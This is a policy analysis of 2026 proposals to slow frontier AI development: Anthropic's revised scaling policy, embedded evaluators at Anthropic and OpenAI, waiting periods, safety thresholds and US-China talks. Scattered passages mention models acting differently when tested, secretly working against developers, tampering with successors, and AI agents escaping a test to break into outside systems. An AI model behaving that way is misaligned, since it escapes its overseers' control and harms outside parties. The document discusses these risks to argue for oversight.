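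How well this argument fits the labs depends on what they expect the race to lead to. A lab would have little to gain from winning if it expected the race to end in a disaster that killed the winner too. The argument makes more sense for someone like Amodei, who believes that a careful developer can build these systems safely and fears what a careless one would do.

The labs can't simply agree with each other to slow down, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. A safety motive may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding,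 although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

Under antitrust law, two labs could adopt the same safety test with fairly little legal risk, but agreeing to delay their next models by two months would carry serious legal risk. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt agreements to delay models from antitrust law or order the delay itself. The law already allows a lab to slow down on its own, and it allows labs to lobby Congress together.

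Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not its competitors did the same. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was clearly ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

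Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors kept going. The company had hoped that its policy would lead to similar rules for the whole industry, but the political climate had turned against regulation. Its tests also gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to show convincingly that a model had crossed a dangerous line. A single company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

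Chris Painter, policy director at the testing organization METR, had read a draft of the new policy. He told the magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. He also worried that without firm thresholds for action, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

The condition that Anthropic must have a lead also weakens the remaining promise. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, quotes him as writing that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore seldom be far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

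### Proposals for a slower pace

In 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested the simplest limit, an agreement among the leading developers to cap the annual growth rate of frontier capability, backed by a new international organization. The cap would always apply, without anyone having to declare an emergency first.

The difficulty is choosing a unit of measurement. On a test marked out of 100, a rise from 50 to 60 is 20% growth and a rise from 90 to 99 is only 10%, though the second may represent a much bigger advance. OpenAI suggested perplexity as one possible measure in its November 2026 statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, welcomed the company's release of data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Perplexity gives a continuous scale, but it could miss much of the improvement from later training, when labs teach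 models to carry out long tasks.

Hassabis would have the standards body coordinate an emergency slowdown, but he didn't say what would count as an emergency or when the labs could speed up again. If the labs ran the slowdown without a law, it would also be the clearest case of the antitrust problem.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The employees wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't say that it already was.

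A copy of the signatures made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories include 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Kaplan also signed, five months after explaining why Anthropic wouldn't promise to stop alone. His two positions are consistent, since the signatories ask for tools that would let everyone slow down at once.

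OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

By September Amodei thought that point had arrived. The first step of his plan was for every frontier lab to admit embedded evaluators. The second, which he called democratic coordination, was for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He didn't give a rate, and the word "unchecked" suggests that a lab could go faster if it had done enough safety work. The third step concerned authoritarian governments. In November he made the second step more specific, proposing that Congress impose a waiting period after each new model and a set of safety thresholds.

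| Proposal | Who triggers the limit | What someone must measure | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap, May 2023 | Nobody, because it always applies | Growth in capability per year | Not stated |
| Hassabis's slowdown, July 2026 | The standards body, in an emergency | Not stated | Not stated |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Left to the future effort | Left to the future effort | Left to the future effort |
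| Amodei's second step, September 2026 | Labs in democracies, with government support | The rate of "unchecked" progress | Not stated |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A lab, by finishing a much stronger model | Days since training ended, and what the model works on | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's thresholds, November 2026 | A model, by reaching a set capability | Capability, safety and security | When the developer meets the standard |

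Only the November rules specify how a limit would end. This makes them easier to turn into law, because a company needs to know when it can start its next model, and a court needs to know when an agency has delayed the company too long.

### Embedded evaluators as the means of verification

A lab can train a model without telling anyone, and outsiders can't see whether a new model is already helping to design the next one. Amodei therefore called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. He wanted a team inside each lab to check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown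 in AI development*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why outsiders who test only a finished model may act too late. A dangerous model could cause harm while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which testing the model alone won't show. And a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argued that examining the final version couldn't have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behavior arose much earlier in development.

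Anthropic was the first to give evaluators inside access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the details of model architecture.

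METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described this arrangement as the top of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less access but can also publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organization SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Only METR had reached the top level by mid-October.

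OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* listed their tasks. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and to test the company's monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyzes the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

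Apollo Research has the best-documented terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers tell where the investigation stopped.

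Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, found the access much too narrow. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

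Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, also concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord, which require less than "employee-like access".

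Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may not have enough access in practice to verify a limit on the pace of development. To confirm that a lab isn't using a new model to build its successor, an evaluator would need a list of the lab's models, records of when each finished training, and logs of what every copy was working on. METR's terms at Anthropic might allow this, but because they exclude architecture, METR could miss some of the changes that make a new model better. At OpenAI, METR's alignment assessment covers a single training run, so METR could complete it without learning whether the company was observing a waiting period elsewhere.

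The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. METR had already faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its staff and another researcher spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

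Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR has no such power, but it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. Outside review may still lead a company to revise what it publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected an update to the public version.

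An evaluator also becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models during the year and later probed its systems, though METR believed they obtained nothing sensitive. Each lab would want to know that an evaluator could protect the lab's secrets.

Amodei's third legislative principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies could no longer end the arrangement at will, and labs that had never volunteered would have to adopt it. Google, for instance, joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in letting METR study its internal models for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but a one-month exercise is much less than continuing access. Congress would have to define the access precisely. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have embedded outsiders, so a law that required only "embedded evaluators"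 might be satisfied by the weaker of their two arrangements.

### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer that finished a substantially more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation's capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Human researchers would study the new model during that time.

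Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, the model may still work on security and safety once Anthropic has judged it safe to use internally, Mynavi News reported.

Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, or 3.0 times a year. If a waiting period adds its full length to that cycle, the lab would finish 2.7 models a year with a 14-day wait, 2.0 with a 60-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would therefore reduce the number of models it finishes by about a tenth at most, while the longest proposed legal wait, 90 days, would reduce it by more than two-fifths.

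The real effect would probably be smaller, because the lab could keep using the previous model, gather data and install chips while it waited. If that work would take longer than the waiting period anyway, the rule might not delay the next model at all.

If research continues with the old model during a wait of *W* days, and would go *s* times faster with the new one, the wait delays the next generation by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait therefore delays it by 30 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and by 12 days if the new model makes research only 25% faster.

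The rule would matter more if AI made the rest of the cycle much shorter. If labs could otherwise produce a new generation every 30 days, a required wait that lengthened the cycle by the full 90 days would bring them back to 3.0 generations a year, the pace in the original example without a wait.

| Wait | Generations a year: 120-day cycle, wait adds fully | 120-day cycle, old model works at half the speed | 30-day cycle, wait adds fully |
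|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The best argument for the control-rod comparison is that the rule would slow labs relatively little while humans still do much of the research, and would slow them more as AI took over that work. But the rule limits only the number of generations. A lab could respond by making each new model a bigger advance on the last, which might be more dangerous than several small steps.

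Labs could also look for ways around the wait. If it starts when training ends, a company could use an unfinished version of the model, or keep training it indefinitely. If the rule covers only substantial improvements, a company could make many smaller ones. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so the exemption for safety work would need policing. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could catch many of these tricks if the law defined them as violations.

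Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. Small-scale research continues. The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

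Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That is about a third of the 120-day cycle in the example, although Anthropic loses the time only once. The delay shows that a lab can slow down somewhat without a law or agreement, at least when it expects to stay competitive. Anthropic alone decides whether the improvements by January are good enough.

### Safety thresholds and who would set them

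The fifth principle would let the authorities stop a developer from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of capability if the developer didn't meet the matching safety and security standards. Unlike the waiting period, this limit has no fixed length. The developer could continue as soon as it met the standards, but would have to stop permanently if it never did.

This closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February. The old Responsible Scaling Policy also linked capability levels to required safeguards and called for a pause when the safeguards were missing. Anthropic had objected to being the only company that paused, and a law that stopped every company at the same threshold would remove that objection.

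It would not solve the other difficulties Anthropic described. Suppose the law required any model able to do a month of AI research without human help to have weights secure against any foreign intelligence service. If no company could meet that standard, the rule would halt all work on such models until the government helped to protect them. If tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached the threshold, the developer and the agency would fight over the result in court.

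Much therefore depends on who sets the thresholds, which Amodei's outline does not specify. Congress could write them into law, but it might need years to correct a mistake. An agency could revise them faster if it could hire people who understood the models. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could revise them faster still, but the companies would then be setting the limits on their own pace of development. The most defensible arrangement seems to be an agency that sets the thresholds with published advice from evaluators and the labs, because someone outside the companies would be accountable for the decision.

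Even an independent agency would have to decide how much risk to tolerate, and testing can't settle that. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to escape control, but they have no special authority to say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable in exchange for new medicines. Congress would therefore have to give the agency some guidance on that decision.

### Too weak, too costly or too convenient

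Many people who fear superintelligence think a speed limit concedes too much. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the employees' letter, resigned in September and warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Singh reported. Some safety researchers want regulation against recursive self-improvement itself. Their objection to the waiting period is strong, because a lab could remove humans from its research entirely and still comply by pausing for 90 days between models. The rule gives people time to intervene but doesn't require their involvement in the research. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, Congress would also have to require human approval at particular stages or set a threshold at which the lab had to stop.

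Amodei replies that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons in his November essay: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei disagrees with supporters of a ban mainly about whether such an agreement is possible, or whether his position depends entirely on his belief that developers can make AI safe.

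Others doubt that Amodei means it. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The six-week delay is modest evidence against this view.

Critics on the other side fear that labs that slow down will lose to those that don't. Freedom Bunker pointed out that Google had released four frontier Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November. This is a good argument against a voluntary slowdown, but a federal law would bind Google too.

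Competition from China is a harder objection to answer, because Congress can't regulate Chinese labs. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If a 90-day wait had its full effect and Chinese developers kept their present speed, American labs would make about 57% as much progress in a year as before, losing about five months of their lead. With a 60-day wait, they would lose four months. These losses are upper estimates, because the wait would probably have less than its full effect and some Chinese progress may depend on copying American models. Amodei thinks the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, especially if it restricts China's access to advanced chips. On these figures, it could do so for a year or two, but a wait with its full effect would use up a six-month lead in 14 to 18 months.

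Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that limits aimed at labs with many lawyers would let the incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. The waiting period is harder to accuse of protecting incumbents than most rules, because it applies when a company advances the frontier, so a challenger that was still catching up could avoid the wait while the leaders observed it.

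The thresholds could have the opposite effect, since an established lab can spread the cost of strong security over far more revenue than a new lab can. All the leading labs would also save money if none had to race to build the next data center. Customers and competitors might get little in return if the labs used the extra time to sell their existing models instead of making the next ones safer. Embedded evaluators could report whether the safety work was happening, and the agency could refuse to let a lab proceed if it wasn't.

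## Which states would set the rules: a coalition, the United States, or a body that includes China

An American law can slow American labs but not Chinese ones. Unless the rules spread to other countries, American companies would have to follow them while some competitors didn't. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's founders each had a different idea of how other countries would come to adopt them, and they differed most over when China would get a say.

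### Three ways for rules to spread

In the June essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would freely share AI chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny both to adversaries. Members would adopt compatible safety tests, defend each other with AI, and spread AI's economic benefits faster among themselves, for example by harmonizing how they approve new drugs. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no regulator.

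The coalition would start with democracies and grow by steadily increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression.

Hassabis would start with an American standard, which would spread through access to the American market. A developer in Paris or Beijing would submit its models for testing to reach American customers, and other governments might then adopt the tests instead of writing their own. Aviation worked somewhat like this for decades, with many countries relying heavily on the FAA's judgment of American aircraft. In March 2019, though, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the FAA did. Other countries follow a leading regulator only while they trust it, and a developer with few American customers has little reason to follow the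 American standard.

The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 would cover large projects in any country from the day it opened, so the United States and China would both have to take part by then.

| Design | Who writes the first rules | Why other countries would follow | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies, together | Chips, defense and economic benefits for members only | Outside, unless it meets the coalition's standards |
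| Hassabis's standard | An American body | Access to the American market | Its companies submit models if they want to sell in the United States |
| OpenAI's 2023 authority | States, by treaty | Shared fear of superintelligence | A member from the start |

### How Amodei's position on China changed

Amodei first described his coalition in October 2024, in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mainly about AI's potential benefits. He called the idea an "entente strategy". Democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to the same resources. They would use AI to gain military superiority while offering its benefits to any country that supported their strategy for promoting democracy. Their rivals would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing, and China could join once it had stopped competing.

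Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. Amodei told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company could now build such models, along with three to five American ones. He concluded that export controls were "even more existentially important" than before.

After the Paris summit in February 2025, Anthropic again treated democratic leadership in AI as its top concern. Its statement asked governments to control the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment so that authoritarian countries couldn't use AI to dominate the world militarily. It also wanted international talks to take security risks more seriously, but it didn't propose an agreement with China. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that the United States and its allies already had a large lead in computing power and mainly had to avoid squandering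 it.

In his June essay, Amodei explained why the lead mattered so much to him. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. A country three years behind, he wrote, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Ideally, in his view, the whole world would join the coalition, but if it didn't, the members would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained committed to repression.

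In September he added a proposal that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. This was the third step of his plan for pacing AI. He cited the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles, according to *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times. The third step wouldn't require China to become a democracy, just as SALT didn't require that of the Soviet Union.

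The change follows from Amodei's decision to slow down. Bauschard (2026) reported in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Once they had used up that lead, they would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too. In 2024 Amodei wanted to win the race, which did not require China's cooperation in this way.

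He still supported export controls in November, when he endorsed bills to tighten them. But the controls now have a second purpose. By extending the American lead, they give American labs more time in which they can slow down.

Bauschard accepts that democracies need to keep up with China but thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, then assuming it will obey the Chinese state. The passage Bauschard quotes partly resolves this, because Amodei gives two separate reasons to fear a Chinese lead. Chinese developers might run risks of losing control that he thinks American companies are working to prevent, or they might avoid those risks and use the AI to dominate democracies militarily. He doesn't say which he considers more likely, but it matters for diplomacy. If both countries fear losing control, they have something to negotiate about, whereas a fear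 of Chinese domination gives the United States a reason to stay ahead.

### OpenAI's American-led group

By 2026 OpenAI was publicly asking for something much weaker than the authority it had proposed in 2023. In May, as Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a possible member. He thought it could resemble the IAEA, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* Governments could build it by linking the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

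OpenAI again called for a US-led coalition on 21 September, two days before Altman addressed the UN Security Council (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). It wanted Washington to use bodies such as CAISI and work with other countries to "develop global technical standards for frontier AI", including standards for recursive self-improvement (company post, quoted in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The proposals also covered how to track the risks of misaligned AI (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

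The authority that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 would have had inspectors and could have restricted what a lab deployed. A network of institutes would write standards and compare test methods, and each government would decide whether to make its own companies follow the standards. The comparison with the IAEA therefore fits the network's possible membership better than its powers. The United States would also lead the network, while OpenAI's founders named no leader for the 2023 authority.

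A network of institutes is much easier to set up, since it needs no treaty and most of the institutes already exist. Ten governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, formed one in November 2024, without China. Its members could agree on how to measure a model's ability to improve its successor, and any later limit on the pace of development would need such a measure. But an American institute that found a dangerous model in China could only tell the Chinese government.

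Altman told his staff privately in October that he still preferred an international regulator like the IAEA. He may have asked for less in public because that was what he thought the Trump administration would accept. David Sacks told Fox in May that talks with China were worth exploring, perhaps on cybersecurity standards, but would be "a little bit limited" because the two countries had to protect themselves from each other.

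### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold a veto. Altman said that if AI was to be democratic, labs in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone, and governments accountable to the public should help shape them. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he wanted countries to ban by agreement any use of AI to make biological weapons, to test models by the same standards, and to report serious incidents through an international system. He also asked for better ways to evaluate models and check that developers comply.

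Most countries have already promised not to develop biological weapons by any method, under the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no inspectors. A new ban that mentioned AI would add little unless governments also made developers test whether their models can help make these weapons and block them from doing so. The other items on Amodei's list would be new, but none needs a world regulator, since national agencies could carry out the tests and report incidents to each other.

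The governments disagreed about how much more to do. The French foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, and his British counterpart said Britain would put AI at the center of its G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He wanted countries to develop their own expertise and to cooperate mainly by sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His position was closer than the US position to what the two American executives wanted.

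### China's answer

China has proposed a world body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put the idea forward at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested that city as the headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as open to all countries and especially useful to developing ones, which would get help with infrastructure, training and access to AI.

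This gives countries without a frontier lab a much clearer reason to join than OpenAI's founders offered in 2023. But the proposal focused far more on sharing AI than on restraining it. Li said the organization would promote cooperation and coordinate rules, and he didn't suggest that it could inspect a lab or block a model. So a country worried about superintelligence could join and still have no power over the companies building it.

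China's official response to the labs' 2026 plans was restrained. Asked on 28 September whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI globally, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the "main channel" (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In late November Fu told the Security Council that countries should not stretch the idea of national security too far, put up technological barriers or encourage confrontation between blocs, the Egyptian news site El-Balad reported. Technological barriers and a bloc are the two main features of Amodei's coalition.

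The state-run press was harsher. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with barriers and "regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. The charge of exclusion is hard to reconcile with the plan's third step, in which Amodei asks democratic governments to seek China's cooperation. It describes the June essay more fairly, and a Chinese official who had read both could reasonably be unsure which to believe.

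### The incident channel and the dialogue

The United States and China made more progress with each other than at the UN. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The deal also included an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

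War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compared the two official accounts. In the American account, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). In the Chinese account, they would continue the dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, so the article treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other.

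Suppose a swarm of agents escapes from an American lab's test and breaks into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. The US government could use the channel to tell them within hours that it was an accident, which company was responsible and how to recognize the agents. This could prevent retaliation if Chinese officials believed the message, but they might doubt it, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. The channel would work better if each side had already reported smaller incidents truthfully. It would also need a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting one, and the published accounts give neither.

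Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two countries had scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November.

Between those dates Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Afterward Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement resembles a 2024 understanding between the two countries about human control over nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military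 SI* noted that the agreement was not in any written statement after the talks. The leaders put other things in writing, including a commitment with Russia to maintain strategic stability and reform the UN (People's Daily's *Full text*, 2026).

Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the same week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which is roughly what Kratsios had told the Security Council.

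Some American think tanks want the dialogue to go further. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development. The Institute for Progress recommended that they draft guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. Bessent's offer to share testing methods is a small step toward this, because the two countries need a common measure of capability before they can agree on a limit.

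### Would denying chips help or hurt an agreement?

Amodei's plan depends on keeping chips from China now and reaching an agreement with it later. For the next year or two, the case for withholding chips is good. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and tighter controls extend the lead to fifteen months. By Amodei's rule, the labs could then slow down by a total of fifteen months without falling behind, which gives them six more months for safety research whether or not China agrees to anything.

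Denying China chips could also give the United States something to trade. In 1979 NATO decided to place new missiles in Europe. It began deploying them in 1983, and in 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy that whole class of weapon. Pressure contributed to the agreement, though a new Soviet leader mattered at least as much, and NATO had offered from the start to negotiate over the missiles. Amodei's June essay, by contrast, describes only one way for an adversary to get the chips, which is to meet the coalition's standards, including the one on repression. The Chinese government is unlikely to change how it rules in exchange for chips, so the offer gives it little reason to negotiate.

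The SALT arms talks, which Amodei cites as a precedent, began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it had proposed international control of atomic energy and promised to give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to be inspected while the Americans kept their bombs, and it tested its own in 1949. Two cases prove little, but these suggest that a country that is far behind may prefer to catch up before agreeing to limits.

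A large lead could make the United States less willing to negotiate, too. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the two countries would declare their largest training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both benefit from the advance notice as long as neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If the leader believes its lead will be decisive, it has little reason to accept monitoring, though the country behind might welcome it. This is a problem for Amodei, who thinks a lead could be decisive. Export controls strong enough to guarantee that lead would give the United States less reason to negotiate just when the labs most needed an agreement.

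There is also a risk of war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to AGI. As the American lead grew, they might think they had little time left to act. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could lead to conflict and prevent any global safety framework.

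Events in 2026 were milder than these warnings suggest. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xi still met Trump three days later, and two days after that United Daily News reported the date for the next AI talks. Denying China chips clearly doesn't stop it from talking, but talking requires it to give up almost nothing, and accepting inspectors would require it to give up much more.

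Denying China chips may also become less effective over time. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was developing its own, although he thought China was probably many years behind. As Chinese factories improve, the United States will lose leverage and a source of information. Inspectors could check imported chips against the maker's sales records, but they would have to trust Chinese records for chips made in China.

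Even friendly countries may not cooperate. The coalition would need the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing and said export controls were his country's own decision. He also opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment, as El-Balad reported, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Amodei supports tighter controls on this equipment.

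Chip controls probably make it easier for American labs to slow down for a while, but harder for the two governments to reach a binding agreement unless Washington is willing to relax the controls in return for inspections. Amodei could combine his two goals by saying which chips China could buy if it accepted particular verified limits on training.

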